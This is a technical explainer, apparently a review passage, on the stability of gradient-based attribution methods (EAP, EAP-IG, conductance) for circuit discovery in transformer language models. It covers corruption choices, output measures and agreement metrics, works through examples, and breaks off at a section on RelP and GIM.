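# Stability of gradient-based attribution across transformer architectures and input types

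## What attribution scores are and what it means for them to be stable

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by the computations inside it. For language models, much of the work is circuit discovery, the search for a small set of the model's parts that carries out one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers can test directly whether a part matters by altering its output and observing how the model's answer changes. A language model has too many parts to test one by one, so researchers usually rank them by an attribution score, which estimates the result of that test using gradients. A gradient measures how fast one number changes as other numbers change slightly, and the software for training neural networks can compute gradients with little computation.

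The researcher uses the ranking to choose which parts go into the circuit, so what they claim about the model depends on it. If another hundred example sentences or another software setting would have put different parts at the top, the claim is in doubt even though every calculation was correct. Scores are stable to the extent that the same parts stay at the top under such changes.

### The transformer as a graph

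The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately.

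Circuit discovery still relies on the picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew of this design. Along every token position runs a residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding. Each head and each MLP block reads from the stream, in the sense that it takes a linear projection of it as input, and then adds its own output to the stream. So the stream at any depth is simply the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier components have added. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and their outputs add up too. (The picture leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that comes before each component reads.)

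Because a component's input is a sum, we can separate what each source contributed to it and represent the model as a graph. The nodes are the embedding, the components and the model's output. An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads what it added. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in most of the early circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in this model. There are so many because every head reads the stream three times: for its query and key, which determine the positions it attends to, and for its value, which determines what it copies from them. Of these edges, 31,320 run into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the output.

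A circuit is a small piece of this graph. The best-known example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced one behaviour of GPT-2 small to 26 of its 144 heads.

### Matched prompts and the three standard tasks

A model does many things at once when it processes a sentence, such as detecting that the text is English, that a name should come next, and that "John" is a more common word than "Mary". To isolate one behaviour, researchers write prompts in pairs. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is as similar as possible except that the right answer changes or the cue for it is gone. Comparing the two prompts cancels out whatever the model does in the same way on both. The researchers also choose an output measure, a single number that measures the contrast between the right answer and the wrong one.

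Three tasks recur throughout the literature on stability.

| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | The key on the cabinet | Probability of plural verbs minus probability of singular verbs |
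| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 | Probability of end years above 41 minus probability of all others |

In IOI the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of the clean version and measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, with the right name ahead 99.3% of the time. When "Sally" replaces the second "John", no name repeats, and the model gives "Mary" and "John" about equal probability. The greater-than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), where the model put on average 81.7 percentage points more probability on valid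 end years than on invalid ones. Changing the start year to 01 removes the cue, because almost any two-digit ending is then valid.

IOI and greater-than prompts come from templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for names, nouns or years. Templates make it easy to produce a thousand pairs that line up token for token. Relying on them also narrows the evidence, because such pairs are much harder to construct for natural text or multi-step behaviour, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out.

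### Activation patching and its cost

An activation is the output of a component on a particular prompt. Activation patching replaces one activation with its value from the other prompt and recomputes everything downstream. The researcher first runs the corrupted prompt and stores all the activations, then runs the clean prompt and records the output measure. The researcher then runs the clean prompt again, this time replacing the output of one component, for example a head, with its stored corrupted value. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the effect of patching that head is −2.0. To patch an edge between two components, the researcher changes only the part of the later component's input that came from the earlier one.

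Clean activations can also be put into a corrupted run, and the two directions test different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls corrupted-into-clean patching "noising", which shows what the behaviour needs, and clean-into-corrupted patching "denoising", which shows what is enough to restore it. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, noising one has no effect because the other still works, whereas denoising either restores the answer. If the answer requires both heads, noising either one removes it, and denoising only one does not restore it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe activation patching as the gold standard. This seems right, provided the result is understood as the exact effect of a particular swap and not as a measure of "importance" in general, which is a vaguer concept.

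Activation patching takes a lot of compute because every edge needs its own forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) on every prompt pair. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 pairs, that is more than 32 million forward passes, and larger models have more edges and slower passes. Hanna and colleagues (2024) still scored all the edges of GPT-2 small by activation patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that it took too much compute on the same model and used it only for the one task in their study that had a smaller network.

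### Attribution patching and EAP

Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate:

effect ≈ gradient · (patched activation − current activation)

The gradient is taken of the output measure with respect to the activation, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose an activation has two entries, currently (1.0, 2.0), and patching would change it to (0.5, 2.4). The difference is (−0.5, 0.4). If the gradient is (2, 1), the estimated effect is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 0.4 = −0.6. In symbols, with $M$ for the output measure, $a$ for the current activation and $\delta$ for the difference, activation patching computes $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$ exactly, and attribution patching computes the first term of its Taylor expansion, $\nabla_a M \cdot \delta$. The estimate is exact if the output measure changes at a constant rate between the current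 activation and the patched one, and inexact if that rate varies.

The method takes little compute because one backward pass, the step that computes gradients during training, yields the gradient for every activation in the model. Two forward passes supply the activations on the two prompts, and each score then requires only multiplication and addition.

The idea dates from 2023, when Nanda wrote up an unfinished project in *Attribution Patching* and estimated the speed-up for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the compute of about four, counting a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so it is around 30,000 times faster. In Nanda's tests on IOI, the estimate was good for the outputs of heads but poor for the first MLP block and for the whole residual stream. He recommended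 using attribution patching to find candidates and then checking them by patching.

Later the same year Syed and colleagues applied the formula to every edge at once and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v M,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. It may seem odd that the gradient does not depend on $u$. The reason lies in the residual stream: the input of $v$ is a sum, and a small push on any one term of a sum moves the total by the same amount. In GPT-2 small, therefore, 157 output differences and 445 input gradients are enough for all 32,491 scores. The researcher takes the absolute value of each score, averages over the prompt pairs, sorts the edges and keeps the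 top $k$ as the circuit. Nothing in the method fixes $k$.

Syed and colleagues tested whether EAP could recover circuits that people had already worked out by hand. Averaged over three tasks, it did better than ACDC, an earlier algorithm that removes edges one at a time by activation patching. EAP has since become the baseline for refinements such as EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

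### Accurate, stable, faithful

A score is accurate if it agrees with what activation patching would show for the same component, prompts and output measure. Syed and colleagues found weak agreement on a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. EAP's scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the real effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were roughly twice as large as those effects. Yet the same scores had recovered known circuits well, presumably because a circuit depends only on which edges rank near the top, and a rough estimate can get that right.

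An attribution score is stable if the score, or the list it leads to, recurs when the data, the settings or the model change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat attribution as a statistical problem. Each edge has an average effect over all sentences of a given kind, which the researcher can only estimate from a finite sample. They use "variance" to mean sensitivity to the sample and "robustness" to mean sensitivity to the analyst's choices (the kind of corruption, the formula, the way of averaging).

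An attribution score can be stable and still be wrong. The four attention heads below are invented examples, and each head's real effect is the same in two samples of prompts.

| Head | Real effect | Gradient score, sample 1 | Gradient score, sample 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An analyst who keeps the top two heads picks B and C both times, and more data of the same kind would not reveal that A is the most important head. The method might miss A if the output measure is flat around A's current activation and drops steeply only farther away, because the gradient would then be close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a method that would score perfectly on stability because it returned the same circuit for every task.

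Scores can also be accurate but unstable. Suppose the real effects of heads A to D are 2.0, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on one prompt and 0.3, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.4 on another, and the gradient scores match them exactly. The top two heads are A and B on the first prompt but C and D on the second. Averaging makes this worse in a way, because the means are 1.15, 0.85, 1.15 and 0.75, so the top two become A and C, which are not the top two on either prompt. A better attribution formula wouldn't help, because the model itself works differently on the two prompts. Méloux and colleagues found that even exact patching effects vary a good deal from one prompt to the next.

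Faithfulness is a property of a circuit, not of attribution scores. A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as it did when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation. Hanna and colleagues (2024) normalize this as $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's output measure on clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the measure with only the circuit left intact. If the measure is 3.5 for the full model on clean prompts, 0.1 for the full model on corrupted prompts, and 3.0 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.9/3.4, or about 0.85.

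Good scores do not guarantee this, because a circuit has to work as a whole. In that study, EAP's circuits for subject-verb agreement reproduced none of GPT-2 small's behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads EAP selected had no incoming edge in the circuit, so they received only corrupted input. The other methods did better because they gave a high score to the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block.

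### Two measures of agreement

To compare circuits, most researchers use the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. The circuits {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} share two of their four distinct components, so $J = 0.5$, although each circuit has two thirds of its members in the other. When two sets of equal size partly overlap, the index is always lower than the fraction of members they share. If each set has $k$ members and they share $m$, then $J = m/(2k - m)$, and the shared fraction is $m/k = 2J/(1+J)$. Méloux and colleagues got an average $J$ of about 0.56 when they resampled their data, which for two equal-sized circuits corresponds to sharing about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest a minimum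 of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which corresponds to about 89%.

The Jaccard index can mislead when circuits differ in size. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares IOI circuits from runs with different random seeds and reports a median Jaccard index of only 0.53, but the median containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one, was 0.93. The runs had mostly found the same core and differed in how much they added to it. An index well above chance can also be too low to establish which edges make up the circuit. Two random sets of 300 edges from GPT-2 small would share about three edges, giving a $J$ of roughly 0.005, so 0.2 is far above chance but still a poor basis for identifying the circuit's edges. The index also doesn't account for which edges differ. Removing one edge from a circuit of 500 gives a $J$ of 0.998, even if the missing edge is the one from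 the embedding to the first MLP block.

The coefficient of variation, or CV, measures the spread of a single score across prompts or samples. It is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. An edge that scores 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 on four prompts has a mean of 1.0, so its standard deviation and CV are both 0.07. An edge that scores 3, −1, 2 and 0 has the same mean, but its standard deviation and CV are both 1.58. When the CV is above 1, the standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of the mean, and a single prompt gives little idea of the size or sign of the effect.

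*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that 9.1% of GPT-2's edges on IOI had both positive and negative scores across ten samples. The average score of such an edge depends on whether one keeps the signs. The second edge above averages 1.0 with signs and 1.5 if one takes absolute values first, as Syed and colleagues did, and that difference can be enough to change its rank. The CV also becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, because it divides by the mean. Most edges in a model have almost no effect on any one task, so a high CV across all edges is hard to interpret without knowing how the edges near the cut-off behave.

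## Choosing the corrupted prompt and the output measure

An attribution score depends on how much a component's activation differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. If the activation is the same on both, the score is zero, even if the model relies heavily on the component. So the choice of corrupted prompt partly determines which components belong in the circuit. Two corruptions can produce different lists of components that are both correct, and more data will not remove the difference.

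IOI is a good example because there are many ways to corrupt the sentence. The names in the clean prompt appear in the order "Mary and John … John", and the right answer is "Mary". The corruptions below follow a similar list in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John, in second place | The right name and its place |
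| John and Mary … Mary | John, in first place | The right name but not its place |
| Mary and John … Sally | None | Whether a name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | All the names, and whether one repeats |

Suppose a head's output encodes only which of the two places holds the repeated name. In the clean prompt, that is the second place. The first corruption moves the repetition to the first place, so the head can get a high score. The second corruption leaves it in the second place, so the head scores zero.

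Something similar happens in GPT-2 small, which has three "name mover" heads that copy a name from the sentence to the output. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) first used the corruption in the top row of the table, and activation patching missed most of them. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three heads. They recommend trying several choices of words to corrupt.

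### Kinds of corruption

**Swapping a name or number** removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. The corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence, so the model's activations stay within their range on normal text. This makes swaps the best default, and Zhang and Nanda recommend them wherever the two prompts can be matched token for token. But a swap is not always a small change. Syed and colleagues used prompts of this kind when they found weak agreement between gradient scores and real effects.

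**Random tokens** remove everything the replaced words contributed, including their part of speech and fit with the rest of the sentence. More components then have different activations on the two prompts, and many of these differences are unrelated to the behaviour under study. The differences are also likely to be larger, which makes a linear estimate less reliable. It helps to replace one word at a time. For example, to study how a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a researcher can randomise "Nobel" in one set of prompts and "Peace" in another to learn which components depend on which word.

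**Gaussian noise** is random numbers added to the embeddings of the key words. It needs no matching sentence, which is convenient, but it gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swaps on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Noise with three times the spread of the embeddings produced a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swaps. Earlier work had used this peak as evidence of where the model stores facts. (Noise does not always give sharper peaks. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swaps did.)

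Their IOI experiments suggest why the two disagree. On clean prompts the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap they attended in the same way, with the two names exchanged. After noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the heads that normally steer the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the cue, though they call this evidence tentative.

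**Mean activations** replace a component's activation with its average over many prompts. This removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. The average may be an activation that the model never produces on any single prompt, but it is usually closer than a swap. If $a$ and $a'$ are activations on two independent prompts from the same distribution, and $\mu$ is their mean, then

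$$\mathbb{E}\|a'-a\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|\mu-a\|^2,$$

so the linear estimate has a shorter distance to cover. Attribution patching also has a peculiarity here. Its formula is linear in the replacement activation, so for a given clean prompt the signed score for the mean is exactly the average of the scores for the individual replacements. The effects of real patches don't average out like this when the model responds nonlinearly.

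Setting an activation to **zero** removes the component's entire output, including the part that is the same on every prompt. On average, this moves the activation at least as far as setting it to its mean does, and much farther if the component has a large constant output. The linear estimate then has to extrapolate a long way, to a point with no special meaning for the model.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zeroing can change which circuit is correct. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so they knew exactly how it worked. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The edge from the input to its one active attention head carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Patching this edge from another prompt therefore changes nothing,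 and the circuit can leave it out. Zeroing the edge removes the position information, so the circuit then has to include it.

Three discovery algorithms had previously seemed to miss part of this circuit. All three used or approximated patching from another prompt, but researchers had scored them against the circuit that zeroing requires. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that patching requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

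### The noise sweep

Unlike the other corruptions, noise has an adjustable amplitude, and the results depend on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that with slightly less noise than usual, a model can recover the right answer despite the corruption. Doubling the amplitude doubles the distance from the clean embeddings, and the leading (second-order) error of a gradient method's linear estimate grows with the square of that distance. The effect of weak noise is therefore easier to approximate, but weak noise may not remove the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

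To measure how amplitude affects the circuits themselves, Méloux and colleagues ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with noise at nine amplitudes (0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5) and compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index. The index's coefficient of variation peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2, meaning that the overlap between pairs of circuits varied most there relative to its mean. The average overlap was not necessarily lowest at that amplitude.

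One possible explanation is that noise of this strength destroys the cue in some draws and leaves it usable in others, so the circuits come from two different situations. The sweep doesn't test this. It does support the earlier warnings that results depend on the noise level, but it doesn't show whether unnatural inputs are the cause. I wouldn't expect 0.2 to carry over to other models, because their embeddings can have a different scale. Méloux and colleagues recommend running a sweep and reporting how the circuit changes, which seems better than looking for one correct amplitude.

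### How the same choices change faithfulness

Researchers testing a circuit also have to choose what replaces everything outside it. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. They then retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. The original test patched whole heads with mean activations and distinguished between token positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

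Patching edges instead of heads gave substantially higher scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which patched edges at specific token positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Patching at every token position lowered the scores. Using activations from individual prompts also gave lower scores than using mean activations, although the difference was statistically clear only for heads. Faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

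The circuit's score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 90%, but averaging the percentages for the two prompts gives 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

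Miller and colleagues conclude that one can't call a circuit optimal for a set of prompts without also specifying the intervention and the output measure. Later work by Méloux and colleagues supports this for discovering circuits as well as testing them. They list the choice between mean and resampled activations among several settings that can change which circuit a gradient method finds.

### Logit difference or probability

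The output measure determines what a gradient is a gradient of. For a task with one right and one wrong answer, the usual choice is between the difference in their logits and a probability. Suppose for simplicity that only two answers are possible. If $d$ is the logit difference, the probability of the right answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dd} = p(1-p).$$

The slope of $p$ with respect to the logit difference is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and falls towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. At $p = 0.99$ it is about 0.01, so a component can change the logit difference considerably with little effect on $p$.

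GPT-2 small's mean logit difference on IOI was 3.56, which in this two-answer case means $p \approx 0.97$. If one head supplied all of it by writing directly to the output, removing that head would lower the probability by 0.47, from 0.97 to 0.5. The linear estimate at the clean prompt would be only 0.10, because the slope there is small. Starting from the corrupted prompt and adding the head's contribution back, the real effect would again be 0.47, but the estimate would be 0.89. With the logit difference as the measure, the estimate would be correct in both directions, at 3.56.

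In this example, saturation multiplies every component's gradient by the same factor, $p(1-p)$, so it does not change the ranking on any one prompt. It does matter when the researcher averages over prompts. A prompt with $p = 0.5$ gets about 25 times the weight of one with $p = 0.99$, so the circuit mostly reflects the prompts on which the model is least certain. The logit difference avoids this weighting, but its gradients can still shrink because most components affect the output through later layers that have their own nonlinearities.

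Another weakness of probability is that it can't fall below zero. Two heads in GPT-2 small work against the right answer on IOI, and Zhang and Nanda checked whether activation patching would detect them. After a swap, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, less than their detection threshold of 0.027. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads, though they could still detect both with the logit difference.

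The choice of output measure can also change where a behaviour appears to be located. In the factual recall experiment with swaps, the effects at the last token of the subject's name were 4.33 times those at the middle tokens when Zhang and Nanda used probability, but only 1.22 times when they used the logit difference.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* also recommends the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. This measure ignores components that raise both logits equally, which is usually what a researcher wants. It can mislead, though, because a corrupted prompt often makes the model favour the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model may then lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals whether this has happened.

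The choice of output measure is less clear for tasks with many right answers. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes the logit difference for subject-verb agreement as the sum of all singular verbs' logits minus the sum for plural verbs. This weights verbs the model would almost never use as heavily as likely ones. A probability difference weights verbs by how likely the model is to produce them, but it can saturate.

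### Why KL divergence gives a zero gradient

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In circuit discovery, researchers use it to compare the model's full output before and after a patch. With $q$ for the original distribution over next tokens and $p$ for the current one,

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

This measure registers changes in either direction, so it can detect components that work against the right answer. However, it also registers changes unrelated to the task.

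A more serious problem for attribution patching is that the divergence $D$ is at its minimum of zero before any patch, so its gradient is zero too. The derivative of $D$ with respect to the logit of token $i$ is $p_i - q_i$, and $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution there. Every one of these derivatives is therefore zero, and by the chain rule so is the gradient for every activation in the model. Every edge gets a score of zero, however large its real effect. If software still returns a ranking, the ranking reflects rounding error.

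Activation patching doesn't have this problem because it measures the divergence after an actual change, so KL divergence suited ACDC, which uses activation patching. Syed and colleagues pointed out the problem when they introduced EAP and used task-specific measures instead. Another solution is to compute gradients at points other than the clean run, where $p$ and $q$ generally differ. EAP-IG, for instance, uses points between the two prompts. This avoids the exactly zero gradient but perhaps not every difficulty, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports numerical problems with KL divergence.

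### What to settle before computing scores

A researcher who picks the corruption after seeing the scores can, without meaning to, pick the one that gives the expected circuit. It is safer to write down the following first:

- **The contrast.** State in a sentence what differs between the prompts and what stays the same, and keep the full list of pairs, including the order of names in each template.
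- **The replacement.** For noise, record the amplitude, the spread of the embeddings and the random seeds. For means, record which prompts went into the average, how many there were, and whether each token position has its own mean.
- **The intervention.** Record whether it applies to components or edges, at which token positions, and on which prompt the gradient is taken.
- **The output measure.** List the exact answer tokens, and say whether averaging comes before or after any division or absolute value.

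Computing the output measure on both prompts of every pair is also worthwhile at this stage. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that the most extreme faithfulness values for single prompts usually came from pairs on which the measure hardly changed, because faithfulness divides by that change. The researcher can set a rule for handling such pairs before knowing how that rule will affect the circuit.

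The plan should include at least one alternative corruption and one alternative measure. A second measure adds almost no computation with activation patching, because it can be calculated from the same forward passes. With gradient scores, it requires another backward pass, which still takes little compute.

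## Choosing the gradient formula

After settling on the prompts and the output measure, the researcher has to choose how to turn gradients into scores. Nearly every formula in use multiplies a slope by the change in an activation from the clean prompt to the corrupted one. The formulas differ in how they obtain the slope, which affects both the compute required and the ranking.

| Formula | Slope | Passes per prompt pair | Problem it addresses |
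|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Gradient on the clean prompt | 2 forward, 1 backward | Patching every edge costs too much |
| Clean-corrupted | Mean of the gradients on the two prompts | 2 forward, 2 backward | The gradient may be flat on one prompt |
| EAP-IG over inputs | Mean gradient over $m$ mixtures of the two prompts | About $m$ forward, $m$ backward | The gradient varies between the prompts |
| EAP-IG over activations | Mean gradient as the activations themselves move | $m$ forward, $m$ backward for each group of activations moved together | Mixing the prompts moves activations unevenly |
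| Conductance (CEAP) | Gradient at each step, weighted by the activation's movement in that step | As for EAP-IG over inputs | Mixing the prompts moves activations unevenly |
| RelP | Coefficient from a backward pass with special rules | 2 forward, 1 backward | Gradients are noisy in deep networks |
| GIM | Gradient from a backward pass with three changes | 2 forward, 1 backward | Components compensate for one another |

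Even the slower formulas need much less compute than activation patching. For each prompt pair, EAP-IG over inputs with 200 steps takes the equivalent of about 600 forward passes, while patching every edge of GPT-2 small takes 32,491.

Other repairs include AtP\*, a more reliable version of attribution patching, and Hessian corrections, which add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion.

### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

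EAP takes the slope on the clean prompt only, so it can miss a component if the output measure is flat there. EAP-IG samples the slope at several points instead. The researcher mixes the embeddings of the clean prompt $x$ and the corrupted prompt $x'$ in evenly spaced proportions, runs the model on each mixture and averages the gradients:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\nabla_v M\left(x+\tfrac{k}{m}(x'-x)\right).$$

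In the earlier IOI example, where one head supplies the whole logit difference, a single gradient estimated the head's effect on the probability at 0.10 or 0.89, depending on the prompt. Averaging the gradient over many points gives the correct effect, 0.47. However, averaging takes more compute and uses mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to real text, such as the point halfway between "John" and "Sally".

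The clean-corrupted formula averages only the slopes at the two ends. It needs one more backward pass than EAP, and in this example it gives 0.49, which is nearly right. It fails when the measure is flat at both ends and steep between them. Suppose swapping the names moves the logit difference from 4 to −4. The probability of the right answer then falls by 0.96, but its slope is only 0.018 at both ends, so the formula estimates a fall of only 0.14.

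EAP-IG over activations mixes the clean and corrupted activations directly, rather than the embeddings. If only one component's activation is changed while the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, the result approaches the exact effect of patching that component as the number of steps $m$ grows. But this takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes for one component, while activation patching takes a single forward pass. The formula therefore saves compute only if many activations are changed together, such as all those in a layer. Each score then also depends on the changes to the other activations in the group.

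Much of the case for EAP-IG over plain EAP rests on how well its circuits work, not on how closely they resemble a reference circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that these two criteria can favor different methods. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuit of about 250 edges overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but only EAP-IG's had good faithfulness. On IOI, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the hand-made circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. On greater-than, the corresponding circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

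### Conductance and the order of branches

EAP-IG over inputs gives every slope the same weight. This is correct if the activation changes by the same amount at every step, but activations inside the model usually don't, because the layers before them are nonlinear. Conductance multiplies each slope by the activation's actual movement during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\left(z_u^{k+1}-z_u^{k}\right)\cdot\nabla_v M\left(x+\tfrac{k}{m}(x'-x)\right),$$

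where $z_u^k$ is the output of $u$ on mixture $k$. Wu, Tonin and Cevher introduced this formula for circuit discovery in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* and called the method conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. It takes about as much compute as EAP-IG, because running the model on the mixtures already produces the activations it needs.

A small hypothetical example shows how the two formulas differ. A model adds the outputs of two branches, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 on the clean prompt to 1 on the corrupted one.

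- The curved branch has activation $\alpha^2$ and outputs the square of its activation. Its output changes by 1.
- The straight branch has activation $\alpha$ and outputs 0.8 times its activation. Its output changes by 0.8.

The curved branch therefore has the larger effect. Both activations change by 1 in total, so under EAP-IG each score is simply the average slope. The straight branch has a slope of 0.8 everywhere and gets 0.8 from either formula. The slope of the curved branch is twice its activation, or $2\alpha^2$, so

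$$\text{EAP-IG: } \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha \approx 0.67, \qquad \text{conductance: } \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\cdot 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 1.$$

EAP-IG puts the branches in the wrong order and conductance puts them in the right one. The curved branch's activation moves slowly at first, when its slope is small, and quickly later, when its slope is large. EAP-IG therefore gives the small slopes too much weight. (Plain EAP does worse still and gives the curved branch a score of zero.)

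These values assume a very large number of steps. With only four steps, the calculation of conductance for the curved branch looks like this:

| Step in $\alpha$ | Slope at the start | Movement of the activation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.156 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.125 | 0.4375 | 0.492 |

The products add up to 0.67, still below 0.8. (EAP-IG gives 0.44 with four steps.) Conductance needs seven steps to get the order right here, and it gives 0.99 with the 200 steps that Wu and colleagues used. Averaging the slopes at the start and end of each step would give exactly 1 even with four steps, because the slope is proportional to the activation in this example. It is therefore worth recording the number of steps and checking whether doubling it changes the circuit.

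Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models whose output is a sum of branches, $F=\sum_b f_b(y_b)$, where $y_b$ is the activation of branch $b$. A formula has additive order preservation if it gives one branch a larger absolute score than another exactly when patching that branch changes the output more. They prove that conductance has this property and that integrated gradients, the formula behind EAP-IG, does not. Conductance has it because the slope for one branch in a sum does not depend on the other branches, so adding up slope times movement gives the full change in $f_b$. They use a counterexample to show that integrated gradients lacks it.

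The theorem covers only branches whose outputs are added together. The residual stream is a sum, but later components process that sum nonlinearly, and attention multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. Wu and colleagues reply that any way of combining branches can be approximated to first order as a sum. This approximation holds for small changes, but the difference between two prompts may not be small.

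Conductance can misrank activations that are multiplied together. Suppose the output is the product of two activations that both fall from 1 to 0 between the clean and the corrupted prompt, one linearly, as $1-\alpha$, and the other as $(1-\alpha)^3$. Patching either one alone on the clean prompt reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1, but conductance gives the linear one 0.25 and the other 0.75. If the model also adds 0.1 times the linear activation to its output, that activation has the larger effect (1.1 against 1.0), yet conductance still ranks it lower (0.35 against 0.75). Plain EAP recovers all of these effects exactly.

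A path method such as conductance may predict the results of single patches less accurately than a method that uses fewer gradients. Conductance divides the total change among the components, while activation patching measures the effect of each component alone. When two components are both necessary, their separate effects add up to more than the total change.

Wu and colleagues found that conductance did not consistently improve faithfulness over EAP-IG. On GPT-2 XL, it reached good faithfulness with fewer edges for nearly all subject-verb templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. They suggest that patching the edges outside the circuit moves the remaining activations off the path on which the formula scored them. The clearer benefit was that when they resampled the data, the circuits conductance found were as similar to one another as those from EAP-IG, or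 more similar.

### Changing the backward pass

Path methods collect more gradients. RelP and GIM instead compute one altered gradient, which makes them about as cheap as EAP.

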